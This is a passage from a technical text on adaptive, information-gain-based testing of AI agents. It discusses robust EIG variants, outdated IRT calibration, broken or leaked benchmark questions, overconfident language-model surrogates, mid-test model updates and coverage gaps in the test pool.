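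Barlas and colleagues found that the robust method often did better when the model was wrong but could do worse when the model was right, as in a drug experiment with only five measurements, where it learned more slowly than ordinary EIG. With ω = 0.2 and a wrong model, the version that only reduces the weight of results made worse predictions as more data arrived. The acquisition function from Tang and colleagues also did far worse than the other methods there. The best value of ω varies between problems, and Barlas and colleagues say few methods exist for choosing it before collecting data.

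Ordinary EIG can tolerate some errors. In the search for hidden objects, it still did well when the assumed noise was only slightly wrong. *MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) simulates a researcher who can run four of ten possible experiments to find out which of five mechanisms explains a machine-learning result. Guo made the researcher's forecasts wrong, or made the real noise greater than assumed, and recorded how often the researcher found the right mechanism.

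| Condition | Random | EIG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 95.9% | 100% |
| Moderate forecast errors | 75.3% | 94.1% |
| Large forecast errors | 50.3% | 64.6% |
| Three times the assumed noise | 73.8% | 94.2% |

EIG won every time, even though the starting beliefs often favoured a wrong mechanism. It helped that the right mechanism was always on the list, the forecast errors were random rather than systematic, and no experiment could run twice. None of these conditions holds for the agent that memorised B. The random method also used the same wrong forecasts to interpret its results, whereas a plain pass rate from random tests needs no forecasts.

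### A wrong prior

A mistaken prior can change which test looks best. Go and Isaac (2022) give a medical example in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*. One blood test almost never misses the disease but gives a false positive for half of healthy patients. Another is wrong about 18% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. If half the patients have the disease, both tests have an EIG of about 0.31 bits. The second test is more informative if fewer patients have it, and the first is if more do.

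The second test's EIG is less sensitive to the prior, so a cautious doctor would choose it. Go and Isaac's *robust expected information gain* applies this idea to any experiment. It approximates the lowest EIG among all priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original. This takes little extra computation and no extra tests, but there is usually no way to know in advance how large the divergence should be.

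Go and Isaac's method wouldn't help with the memorised test, because they treat the outcome probabilities as certain, and with those probabilities B is far more informative than A for any prior between 30% and 70%. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) deals with misspecification more generally by choosing the experiment with the best worst case. Its robust version of EIG is a different kind of mutual information, named after Robin Sibson.

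### Old calibration and broken questions

IRT parameters can become outdated even if they were accurate for earlier models. Suppose half of a benchmark is about coding and half about law, and all the questions were equally hard for earlier models. A new model with extra training in coding passes 88% of the coding questions but 50% of the law questions, so its true score is 69%.

If the coding questions have slightly higher estimated discrimination, an adaptive test that assumes a single ability will choose only those. The model's ability will look high, and the surrogate will also predict a score of about 88% on the law questions. A random sample of both kinds of question would give 69% on average. The tester could find the mistake by asking ten random law questions. The model has an 83% chance of passing six or fewer, a result with only about a 2% probability under the surrogate.

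The lasting solution is recalibration. She and Lin recommend it after any material change to an agent's models, prompts, tools or execution system, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also advise running the full benchmark occasionally to check the estimates. For example, if a company normally runs 200 of the 519 questions, running the full set every 20th time adds an average of about 16 questions per run, or 8%.

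Recalibrating on a fixed schedule may be unnecessary if the agent changes slowly. She and Lin suggest that slow change explains why one day of calibration runs worked about as well as four weeks for their fixed lists.

Broken questions are most dangerous when they break after calibration. Hofmann and colleagues found that adaptive tests tend not to select questions whose answer key was wrong from the start, because these usually have low estimated discrimination. But suppose test B depends on a web page that has gone offline since calibration. Its past results still separate weak agents from strong ones, so the company keeps choosing it. A strong agent will fail it three times, and the estimated probability that the agent is strong will drop to 1.5%.

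The company can check a suspicious question by running an earlier agent known to be strong on it. If the question still works, this agent has only a 0.8% chance of failing three times in a row. The check takes three tests per question, so it makes sense only for questions that strongly influence the result. Leaked questions need a different check, such as new versions of the same tasks, because an earlier agent may not have seen the leak.

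### Overconfidence at the start

A poor surrogate does the most harm early in a test. She and Lin tried a one-ability adaptive test that needed about 150 questions before it estimated the full score clearly better than random sampling did. It also ranked runs less accurately at first. After 50 questions, its rank correlation with the full results was 0.70, compared with 0.84 for random sampling. The version with several abilities did well from the start with the same calibration data, so the early errors probably came from the oversimplified model.

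A tester who doesn't trust her surrogate can begin with random tests. If a random test gives two thirds as much information as the best one, as in the earlier pool with evenly spread pass probabilities, then 30 random tests give as much information as 20 well-chosen ones, so the precaution takes ten extra tests.

Language models can also be overconfident surrogates. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of biological results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses better than chance, but their probabilities had no lower squared error than answering 50% every time.

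The models also tended to update more than the evidence justified. If a surrogate doubled the weight of each result, two passes on B would give "strong" a probability of 99.6% instead of 94%, and the company would stop one test early.

Igoe and colleagues trained an open model on forecasts with known answers. When choosing experiments, the trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. Better calibration may not explain all of the difference, because the training also improved the model's ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A simple rescaling of the original model's probabilities came close to the trained model's calibration, but rescaling also requires known outcomes. An evaluator could take these from earlier agents' results, without running new tests.

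### A system that changes during the test

If a developer updates a hosted model during testing, the tester combines results from two different systems. If the company is already 98.5% sure of "strong", another run of B has an EIG of 0.018 bits, so it has little reason to keep testing after an update, even though the old results may no longer apply.

Adaptive choice also makes the change harder to see, because the pass rate stays near 50% whether or not the system has improved. If the questions came in random order, a large improvement would raise the pass rate.

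The simplest solution is to test a fixed version. If the developer doesn't offer one, the tester can repeat some of the first tests at the end. Ten repeats will reveal only a drastic change, because at a pass rate near 50% the difference between two independent sets of ten results has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With two sets of 100, it is 7 points. If she knows that the system was updated, she can start again from her original prior, but this discards the results of all the tests she has already run.

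### Failures outside the pool

An acquisition function can rank only the tests in the candidate pool. If none of them involves a corrupted database, the tester won't learn how the agent handles one, whether she chooses tests by EIG or at random. This would be true even if the surrogate were perfect or she ran every test in the pool.

The missing tasks also limit how well a score predicts performance in use. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the pool, but 5% of its real work is of a kind the pool leaves out. Its pass rate in use could be from 76% to 81%. The range is narrow, but if the missing tasks include deleting customer records, failures on them could matter more than all the others together.

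To look for gaps, the tester can take a random sample of real jobs and check whether each one resembles a test in the pool. If 5% of jobs don't, a sample of 59 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. She can do this by reading the jobs, without running any tests, but she has to write and calibrate new tests to fill any gaps she finds. If the system isn't in use yet, she has no real jobs to sample and has to rely on records from similar systems and on people's ideas of what could go wrong.
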